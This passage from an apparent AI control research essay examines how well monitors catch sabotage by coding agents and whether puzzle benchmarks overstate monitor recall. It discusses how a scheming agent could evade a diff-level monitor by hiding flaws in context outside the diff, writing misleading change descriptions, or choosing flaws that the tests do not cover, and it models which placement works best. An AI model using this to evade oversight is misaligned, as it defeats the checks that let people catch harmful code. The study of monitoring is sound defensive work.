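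One task was to decide whether a piece of a diff needed further review. The four closed models averaged an F1 score of 36 with the diff alone, 52 with both versions of the surrounding code, and 64 with both descriptions. Hu and colleagues conclude that knowing the purpose of a change helps more than seeing the code around it.

That conclusion is weaker than the F1 scores make it seem. Half of the examples came from changes that the projects had accepted and half from changes they hadn't, so a model that always gave the positive answer would get an F1 score of about 67. The descriptions raised the closed models' average accuracy from 28% to 50%, which is no better than random guessing, so much of the gain in F1 may have come from giving the positive answer more often. The pattern also doesn't hold for the open-weight models, whose average F1 score was 54 with both descriptions and 55 with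 just the new version of the surrounding code.

In another task, the models had to identify the line a reviewer had commented on. The closed models' first guess was right 16.4% of the time with the diff alone, 18.5% with both descriptions and 16.0% with both versions of the surrounding code. For the open-weight models, the figures were 20.1%, 19.6% and 18.7%. Written context helped the closed models a little here, and surrounding code helped neither group.

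The surrounding code never extended beyond the enclosing function or class, so the experiment didn't test whether code from other files helps. For the invoice change, it would have included the rest of the page's function but not `get_invoice`.

Descriptions can also mislead a monitor, because the coding agent usually writes them. An agent trying to hide a flaw could describe the harmful line as a necessary part of the fix. The issue is safer evidence if a person wrote it before the agent started. A monitor could compare the diff with the issue and look more closely at edits that the issue doesn't call for.

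### Long files

A model may also miss a flaw because it has too much to read. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two Mixtral models, all from 2024 or earlier. They collected 794 files with known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder. They told each model which type to look for and asked it to copy out the faulty line.

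The models were less likely to find a flaw in a longer file, or further down in a file. Because flaws can appear further down in longer files, Sovrano and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. They placed each of 15 flaws at different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. The models often missed flaws near the end of the longer files, and their wrong guesses clustered near the beginning. Even the longest files fit within every model's input limit, so the models had received the code they overlooked.

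Cutting the files into pieces, using the best size for each model and type of flaw, raised recall by an average of 37% relative to whole files. GPT-4o's recall for path traversal rose from 57% to 67% with pieces of up to 6,500 characters, and its recall for cross-site scripting rose from 31% to 41% with pieces of up to 500 characters.

Smaller pieces also caused more false alarms, mostly because they left out relevant code. For example, every model flagged a database query containing user input because the code that sanitised the input was in another piece. In terms of the earlier bound on recall, splitting the file raised *t*, the monitor's recall on flaws it could in principle recognise, but it also made more harmless code look the same as harmful code.

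False alarms can also accumulate because there are more pieces to judge. A 25,000-character file splits into 50 pieces of 500 characters. If the monitor wrongly and independently flagged 2% of harmless pieces, it would raise at least one false alarm on 64% of harmless files of that length.

The effect of length differs between models. The literature review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) describes a study in which Llama models raised more false alarms on longer code, while DeepSeek models tended to do the opposite. Later models may handle long files much better, so the piece sizes that worked best in 2024 are probably a poor guide now.

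### Agents searching whole repositories

An agent that can search a repository may still miss a flaw in it. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is a test based on 184 security advisories from 23 popular projects. The agent received the vulnerable repository and the text of the advisory, which described the kind of flaw to look for. It had to find where an attacker's request enters the program, where the damage happens, and the steps between them.

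On the 31 advisories with the longest paths (nine or more steps), the best agent found 7 (23%). This agent was the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in OpenHands, a program that gives a model tools and manages its work. The same model found only 3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent program. GLM-5.2 did better in Claude Code, finding 4 there and 2 in OpenHands. With only 31 advisories, some of this variation could be chance, but a monitor's performance doesn't depend on the model alone.

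Flaws with longer paths were harder to find. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, found 6% of the flaws with paths of up to seven steps, 3% of those with eight, and none of those with nine or more. The scoring was strict: an agent had to place both ends of the path within five lines of the reference answer, so it could fully understand a flaw and still fail by naming a starting point outside that range. Ji and colleagues didn't test the strongest closed models of the time.

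Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less information in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, a September 2026 test that used 500 known vulnerabilities from 290 repositories. The agent received a general description of a type of weakness, such as missing input checks, and could use up to 15 commands to search and read files. It then had to name the files that the eventual repair changed. In a second round, the agent searched the repaired version, where the right answer was to report finding nothing.

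GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of 27 models, but it identified an average of only 22% of the right files (its recall). It also flagged at least one file in 72% of the repaired repositories. Some of those flags may have been correct, since a repaired repository can contain other flaws. At the default setting, its recall was 21% and it flagged files in 81% of the repaired repositories. As in OpenAI's experiment, extra reasoning reduced flags in repaired repositories much more than it raised recall.

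The models did much worse on larger repositories. The average F1 score across all 27 models was 0.60 for repositories under 100 kilobytes and 0.06 for those over 10 megabytes. The models were limited to 15 commands, which is few for a project with thousands of files, and in about a third of the imperfect attempts the model used nearly all its commands without giving an answer.

A monitor reviewing a change has an easier job than these agents did, because the diff shows it where to start. The 22% is therefore a poor estimate of how many harmful changes a monitor would catch. The result is better evidence that an agent with repository access may still need a large budget.

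### Searches by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found the FFmpeg flaw, has searched codebases with far more resources. Its search of FFmpeg cost $10,000, while one GPT-5.5 attempt in the test by Priyanshu and colleagues cost about 28 cents, a difference of more than 30,000 times.

In *Myths in R2Land* (November 2026), pancake, the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, describes how such a search works. Anthropic's scanner first builds the program with AddressSanitizer, which reports memory errors while a program runs. It then runs the program, produces inputs that reproduce each fault, and checks its findings. The maintainer received 372 reports, each with steps to reproduce the problem, and spotted no false alarms.

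Anthropic's larger effort covered just over 1,000 open-source projects, according to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. By 22 May 2026, it had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, so the share of real flaws among the other 21,119 could be quite different.

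Anthropic reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the candidates that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were serious enough to keep a high or critical rating.

Some ratings were too high because severity depended on facts outside the code. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. A monitor that had read the entire repository could make the same mistake if it didn't know who held such credentials.

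Results also differed between projects. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but the maintainers rejected four of them, according to etn.se. Other AI tools had already helped remove a few hundred bugs from curl, so there may have been few real flaws left to find.

### Why a large number of findings doesn't give recall

Calculating recall requires knowing how many flaws exist, and nobody knows that for a real codebase. The same list of 20,000 real flaws found by Mythos would mean 80% recall if the code contained 25,000 flaws, but only 10% if it contained 200,000.

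A scan can find real bugs and still miss many others, as the history of radare2 suggests. Before the Mythos scan, pancake had fixed every bug from an earlier scan with an OpenAI tool. Mythos then reported 372 more. If, for illustration, the earlier scan had found 100 flaws and all 372 were already present, it would have caught at most 21% of the total (100 of 472). The Mythos scan may have missed many flaws too.

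Comparing two separate searches of the same version can give an estimate of recall. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The first search found half of the second's flaws, so its recall is about 50%, and the codebase has about 200 flaws. But this assumes that the second search is as likely to find a flaw the first one missed as a flaw the first one found. Two language models probably find many of the same easy flaws and miss many of the same hard ones, which would make the estimate of recall too high.

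Researchers can also measure recall on a list of known flaws. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* mentions a study in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the flaws linked to Mythos. A test like this gives a real recall figure, but only for flaws that a model has already found.

The 90.8% figure is precision, and it doesn't give a false-positive rate for code review either. A reviewer needs to know how often the system would flag a harmless change, and these searches didn't examine individual changes. Their method of confirming flaws also works better for some kinds than others. A memory error produces a crash report, but a program that sends one customer's invoice to another appears to work normally. To confirm that flaw, the tester has to know that customers are allowed to see only their own invoices.

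### What reconciles the results

The studies that varied the reviewer's context differed in how the context reached the model and in which models they tested:

| Study | Models | How the context arrived | Effect of more context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open-weight models up to early 2025 | Supplied | Depended on the task and the kind of context |
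| Yildiz and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024 | Supplied, or looked up by the model | Lookups usually helped more than supplied code |
| Trębacz and colleagues | GPT-5, from 2025 | Looked up by the model, which could also run code | More serious problems found and fewer false alarms |
| Kumar | Eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | Lower overall scores |

Whether a model is given context or looks it up explains a good deal of the difference in results, because only a model that can look up code can follow up on possible flaws it notices. But when GPT-4o worked step by step, it did almost as well with supplied functions as with lookups, so supplying well-chosen code in advance may sometimes be enough.

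The amount of added context probably matters too. Kumar's fullest input had about 500 tokens more than the smallest, which is often too little to include the code needed to tell whether a change is vulnerable. An agent that can keep opening files avoids this problem unless it runs out of commands first.

Model strength only partly explains these results. Weak models seem easy to distract, and UniXcoder and CodeBERT also got worse when given raw surrounding code. But Sonnet 4.6, although much newer than GPT-4o, still lost about a third of its score in Kumar's test. A stronger model may make better use of a repository but not of a badly chosen excerpt.

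The tasks and scoring also differed. Kumar counted a problem as found only if a human reviewer had raised it, and most such comments concern ordinary code quality. OpenAI's evaluators could credit a correct finding that the original reviewers had missed. Extra context might lead a model to raise valid new problems, which would improve its results much more in OpenAI's evaluation than in Kumar's.

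Letting a capable model search the repository and run code is the better-supported choice for a monitor, but the evidence comes mainly from one company's evaluation of its own reviewer and a small advantage for agents built on older models. The Mythos results, from May to November 2026, show what a well-funded search can find, but they don't compare it with a reviewer that had less context.

A more direct test would give one current model the same harmful and harmless changes under four conditions: the diff alone, the diff with preselected code, the diff with repository search, and the diff with both search and execution. The harmful changes would have to include many whose danger depends on code outside the diff. The testers would set the model's threshold in each condition to give the same false-positive rate, then compare recall. None of the studies in the table did this.

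## Whether self-contained puzzles understate the difficulty

Without a direct test of that kind, the claim that puzzle scores flatter monitors rests on an argument with four premises:

1. In a self-contained puzzle, everything needed for the verdict is in view.
2. In real codebases, some harmful changes are context-dependent.
3. At the same false-positive rate, monitors catch fewer of those changes than of the ones they can judge from the diff.
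4. An agent that wanted to do damage would favour them.

If the first three are true, recall on puzzles overstates recall in deployment, and the fourth makes the gap larger. Research on overseeing untrusted models has often scored monitors on puzzles with planted flaws, so the argument matters for judging how far those scores apply to real code.

### Reweighting a puzzle score

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the flaws in a set of puzzles, and does equally well on real changes when the diff shows the flaw. It does worse when the evidence is elsewhere:

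| Where the evidence lies | Share of harmful changes | Recall | Share × recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the diff | 60% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Elsewhere in the same file | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| In other files or outside the repository | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| All harmful changes | 100% | | 0.68 |

The monitor's overall recall is 0.68, not 0.9. All the shares and recall figures in the table are illustrative. The closest measured shares come from Kumar's tables, which put 66%, 21% and 12% of pull requests in roughly these categories. Those shares would give an overall recall of 0.72, but they are based on ordinary review comments. Nobody has measured the shares for sabotage, or the three recall figures at a single false-positive rate.

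The gap between the two scores has a simple form. Let *c* be the share of harmful changes whose evidence lies outside the diff, *r*₁ the recall on changes that the diff gives away, and *r*₂ the recall on the rest. Then

overall recall = *r*₁ − *c*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *c* is 0.4 and *r*₂ averages 0.35, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.22. A puzzle measures only *r*₁. Premise 2 is that *c* is above zero, premise 3 that *r*₂ is below *r*₁, and premise 4 that *c* is larger for sabotage than for accidents.

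The calculation also assumes that a threshold chosen on puzzles gives the same false-positive rate on real changes. If the monitor flagged 2% of honest puzzle solutions but 6% of ordinary pull requests, the operator would have to raise the threshold to get back to 2%, and recall would probably fall in all three rows.

### Short programs can be hard to check

Code can be hard to judge even when all the evidence is in view. A contest solution can fit a clever algorithm into 20 lines, and a reader may read every line without seeing why it fails on one unusual input. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested whether models could find inputs that make incorrect solutions from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fail. The models often couldn't, even with a correct solution to compare against. Current models are much better at such problems, so they probably fail less often.

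People can also hide a flaw in a short program on purpose. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write malicious code that is meant to look harmless. The 2015 theme was checking nuclear warheads, and the winning program could lead an inspector to accept a fake warhead as real. Professor Craver, who announced the result, called the code "completely innocent, simple, short and readable", according to NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, reviewed public examples and concluded that malicious source code can look benign to human reviewers.

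Most pull requests contain simpler logic than a contest problem, so a monitor might do better on a real diff that shows its flaw than on a puzzle. This does not affect premise 1, which concerns what the monitor receives and not how hard it is to read, but it may undermine the conclusion that puzzles understate the difficulty. Suppose the monitor's recall is 0.7 on puzzles and 0.95 on real diffs that show their flaw. With the other figures unchanged, its overall recall on real code is 0.57 + 0.125 + 0.015 = 0.71, about the same as its puzzle score. If the puzzles were harder still, they would overstate the difficulty of monitoring real code.

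### The share of flaws that depend on context

Most of the evidence for premise 2 came from functions, but a monitor reads diffs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffs in *VulContextBench*. They collected 307 commits that other researchers or an automatic tool had blamed for a known vulnerability, checked each against the project's history, and kept 111. For each one, an annotator marked the code needed to establish the flaw. This averaged about four blocks in two files, including the changed code.

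GPT-5.5 then judged whether each commit introduced a vulnerability and, if so, what it was. It identified the vulnerability in 27% of attempts from the diff alone and in 75% when it also had the marked code. This is strong evidence that many real diffs don't contain enough information for a capable model to recognise the vulnerability.

The 48-point difference probably overstates how much extra code helps a monitor. The annotator knew the answer when choosing the code, so the selection hinted at where to look. The test also can't measure how many false alarms the extra code would have caused, because every commit was harmful.

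A more basic objection is that these flaws were accidents, which may be poor evidence about sabotage. They had also got past review, like the flaws that Risse and colleagues studied, so they probably depend on context more often than flaws in general. Li and colleagues introduced a bias in the other direction by excluding latent flaws that only a later commit exposed to attackers, which are among the hardest for a diff-level monitor to catch.

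A deliberate agent's mix could differ from both. It may get only small tasks that touch one file, or it may be free to choose where to work. The argument holds as long as some of the agent's harmful changes are context-dependent, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how many are. With the illustrative recall figures, having 10% of them depend on code outside the diff would lower the monitor's recall by 5.5 points, and having 80% do so would lower it by 44.

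### Clues that only a repository provides

Premise 3 follows from the earlier bound on recall when a change looks exactly like a harmless one. If the monitor can see more than the diff, the premise has to be tested empirically, and most published tests can't show whether it's true because they don't hold the false-positive rate fixed.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on vulnerable functions with and without related code. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% of one group of functions as vulnerable when given only their own code, and 54% when also given the functions they called. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 98%. But the test contained no safe functions, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-4.1 Mini got worse at finding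 flaws or just became less likely to call any function vulnerable.

High recall often comes with many false alarms. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), four of the six frontier models had recall of at least 95% on C code, but no more than 58% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable.

A repository also contains clues that a puzzle lacks. If the shop has a test in which one customer requests another's invoice, the test fails when someone merges the dangerous version of the download button. A type checker can reject a call that leaves out the customer's identity. If the project's history shows that a developer added a check after a security report, a change that deletes the check is suspicious. An edit to the login code needs an explanation if the task was to change a button's colour.

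A diff-level monitor has no access to most of these clues. A puzzle also gives the monitor a complete specification, which is usually more precise than the description of a bug. A coding agent can read the repository's tests before it chooses a flaw, so it can look for one that they don't cover.

For a monitor with search and execution tools, though, this objection is a good reason to think puzzles overstate the difficulty. These tools add little on a puzzle, so a puzzle score doesn't reflect their benefit. If they raised recall in the second and third rows of the table to 0.8 and 0.6, overall recall would be 0.83, not far below the puzzle score. If the clues also raised recall in the first row to 0.98, overall recall would be 0.88.

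Access to the repository doesn't guarantee figures like these. In VulnGym, agents found far fewer of the flaws with long paths. Li and colleagues also let seven models search the repositories behind their 111 commits. The models opened 73% to 92% of the marked code, but cited only 9% to 36% of it as evidence in their final reports. Brief reports may explain some of that difference. Still, the models were worst at citing and correctly labelling the definitions and settings elsewhere that the changed code depended on. Their average recall for these was 12%, compared with 41% for the code that introduced the flaw.

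### What a saboteur would choose

An agent that knows its monitor reads only diffs has a reason to put the evidence outside the diff. But a flaw that depends on several files is harder to build, because the agent has to understand all of them, keep the program working and rely on nobody editing the other files first. It also may not know the production settings.

Suppose an attempt produces a working flaw with probability *s*, and the monitor catches such attempts with probability *r*. The agent then succeeds with probability *s*(1 − *r*), if whether the flaw works has no effect on whether the monitor flags it. With the recall figures from the table and some invented values of *s*:

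| Where the evidence lies | Chance that the flaw works | Chance that the monitor misses it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the diff | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Elsewhere in the same file | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| In other files or outside the repository | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The agent does best with the middle kind, so the monitor's recall against it would be 0.5, well below the puzzle score of 0.9 but well above the worst case of 0.1. If the agent could choose only between the first and third kinds, it would do better with the third unless that kind were at most one-ninth as likely to work as the first.

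This objection therefore weakens premise 4 but doesn't reverse it, and it doesn't suggest that puzzles are too hard. It also applies only when the agent has to build every part of the flaw. At the second shop, `get_invoice` already returns anyone's invoice, so the agent only has to call that function. A large codebase probably contains many such weaknesses, though an agent can use only those that fit its tasks.

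Models are also getting better at building across files. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models have to add features to existing repositories without breaking anything, OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These tasks don't involve hiding flaws, and passing tests is a weaker requirement than working in production. But an agent that can reliably add a feature across several files has most of the skills it would need to spread a flaw across them.

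### High scores from word counts

The starting figure of 0.9 could be misleading, because a detector can score well without identifying the flaws if the harmful and harmless examples differ in some irrelevant way.

Risse and colleagues tested this on the three collections of C code that their 300 functions came from. They trained a simple classifier made of many small decision trees, using only how often each word appeared in a function. Without the order of the words, it couldn't distinguish a check that came before the operation it was meant to protect from one that came after. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 scores with those of leading detectors and of a detector that flags every function, which scores 2*v*/(1 + *v*) when a share *v* of the functions is vulnerable.

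| Collection | Share labelled vulnerable | Flagging everything | Word counts | Leading detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The evidence is clearest on BigVul, where word counts achieved most of the best published score, so a high score there doesn't show that a detector can find vulnerabilities. On Devign, flagging every function gets about the same F1 score as word counts or the leading detector, so accuracy is more informative. Word counts reached 63% accuracy and the leading detector 68%, compared with about 52% for calling every function safe. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless.

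Risse and colleagues showed that a detector could rely on such shortcuts, but they don't claim to have proved that the leading detectors do. Puzzles may have the same weakness. If planted flaws tend to make a solution longer, or to add a branch for one odd input, a monitor could learn to flag those features, and its score would then drop against an agent that avoided them. Training a word-count classifier on the puzzles would be a simple way to check for this.

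### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

Testing a detector on both a vulnerable function and its repaired version makes shortcuts harder, because the two share most of their text. Risse and Böhme (2024), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found that detectors with up to 70% accuracy on ordinary tests couldn't tell the two versions apart. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models trained to detect flaws without explaining their reasoning. These models flagged repaired code as vulnerable because it resembled vulnerable code in their training data.

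Newer general-purpose models still have this problem. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* tested seven models on 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score (0.67), but it called both versions vulnerable in 82% of pairs and got only 11% of pairs right. Grok 4.3 got the most pairs right (25%), and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18%. Across all combinations of model and collection, F1 scores closely followed how often a model flagged both versions and were almost unrelated to how many pairs it got right.

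The explanations were also weak. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same code.

These results show that an ordinary score can look respectable even when the model is barely responding to the flaw. They don't show that the models can't recognise flaws, because the models were given single functions, which often don't contain enough information to tell whether the code is flawed.

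Even pairs can contain a shortcut. In the set of 1,000, the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, because most repairs add a check. A rule that called the shorter version vulnerable would have been right 87.5% of the time without reading the code.

### Private code and real maintainers

Models may also have been trained on the answers, because companies use much of the internet as training data. Anyone can download the reports and repairs for public vulnerabilities, and old contest problems are just as public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a popular set of repository tasks as increasingly contaminated in this way.

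*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser et al., 2025) compares how well models find vulnerabilities in public code and in code that no model could have seen. The test used 100 known vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial product with 1.7 million lines of code. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the full text of the files that the fix later changed and had to name the vulnerable methods.

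Average precision fell from 56% on the public code to 34% on the private code, and average recall fell from 67% to 45%. A change in how readily a model raises alarms doesn't easily explain both drops, because it would normally raise one measure while lowering the other.

Dozono and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on the public code, but the two sets also differ in other ways. In the access control category, all 46 public flaws are path traversal, while Teamscale's 25 probably include missing permission checks, which are harder to find. The F1 score fell by about 27 points in this category and by 16 for injection flaws, where GPT-4o didn't get worse at all. A comparison of older and newer public flaws was inconclusive. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on only one private system, so it is a reason for caution about public tests, but its results can't be used to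 correct a puzzle score.

Evidence from code writing supports the same conclusion. In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know which pull requests came from an AI. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found that they would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. Their reasons included poor style, failure to fix the original problem and damage to other code in the repository.

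METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after review. The most recent agent in the study dates from 2025. The study also tested agents that write code rather than monitors that check it, so it supports only the general point that success on a clean, automatically scored task can overstate success in a working repository.

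The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches they reviewed, even though their projects had accepted all of them. If experts disagree this much about ordinary patches, their opinions are a weak basis for labelling changes harmful or harmless in a test of monitors.

### The same diff in two codebases

A better test would put the same diff into two codebases, one where it is harmful and one where it is harmless. The two online shops are an example. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues describe a real flaw in libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories, that could provide another. One function could report success while returning a null pointer, and a function in another file used the pointer without checking it. A tester could make a harmless version of the codebase by adding the check to the second file. The diff that introduced the first function would be the same in both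 versions.

Such pairs may not be hard to invent, since Risse and colleagues could think of a dangerous setting for most of the secure functions they tried. Building working versions takes more effort. For each pair, the tester should write an attack that succeeds in the harmful codebase and fails in the other, so that the labels don't depend on opinions about harm. The project's ordinary tests should pass in both. The safe codebase shouldn't always be the longer one, and a word-count classifier trained on the surrounding code should do no better than chance.

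The score should depend on whether the monitor tells the two versions apart. A monitor that ignored the codebase and flagged each version independently with probability *p* would get a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and exactly backwards with the same probability. Subtracting the backwards pairs from the correct ones therefore gives this monitor an average score of zero for any *p*.

This provides a check on the test. A monitor that receives only the diff gets the same input for both versions, so its net score should be close to zero. If it isn't, either the input reveals something about the codebase or the model memorized the project during training.

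The tester can then vary what the monitor receives, from the diff alone to tools for searching and running the code. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) changes one piece of context at a time for models that write code. It uses 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with the security-relevant code in each repository labeled. When the model was shown an insecure example, the share of code that worked but was exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points, even when the relevant safeguard was also in view. Similar edits could show which piece of context changes a monitor's verdict.

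The tester also needs a large set of ordinary harmless changes, separate from the pairs, to set the false-positive rate. At a rate of 2%, 100 changes would produce only about two false alarms, too few to set a threshold reliably. 1,000 changes would produce about 20, and the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 3%. The monitor must give a graded score so that the tester can adjust the threshold for each level of context.

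Evaluations should then report recall separately by where the evidence of the flaw is found: the diff, the same file, other files, settings, dependencies and the build, or later changes. The first group needs its own examples, because when the diff alone reveals a flaw, no harmless change can have the same diff. Running the same monitors on puzzles at the same false-positive rate would show whether recall on puzzles matches recall on the first group, as the reweighting assumes.

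The pairs can't show how common each kind of sabotage would be, because the tester decides how many of each to build. To estimate how common each kind is, testers could give a capable agent ordinary tasks in an isolated copy of a repository, tell it what the monitor sees, and record which kinds of flaw it chooses and how often they work. The results would apply only to that agent and those tasks, and a stronger agent might choose differently.
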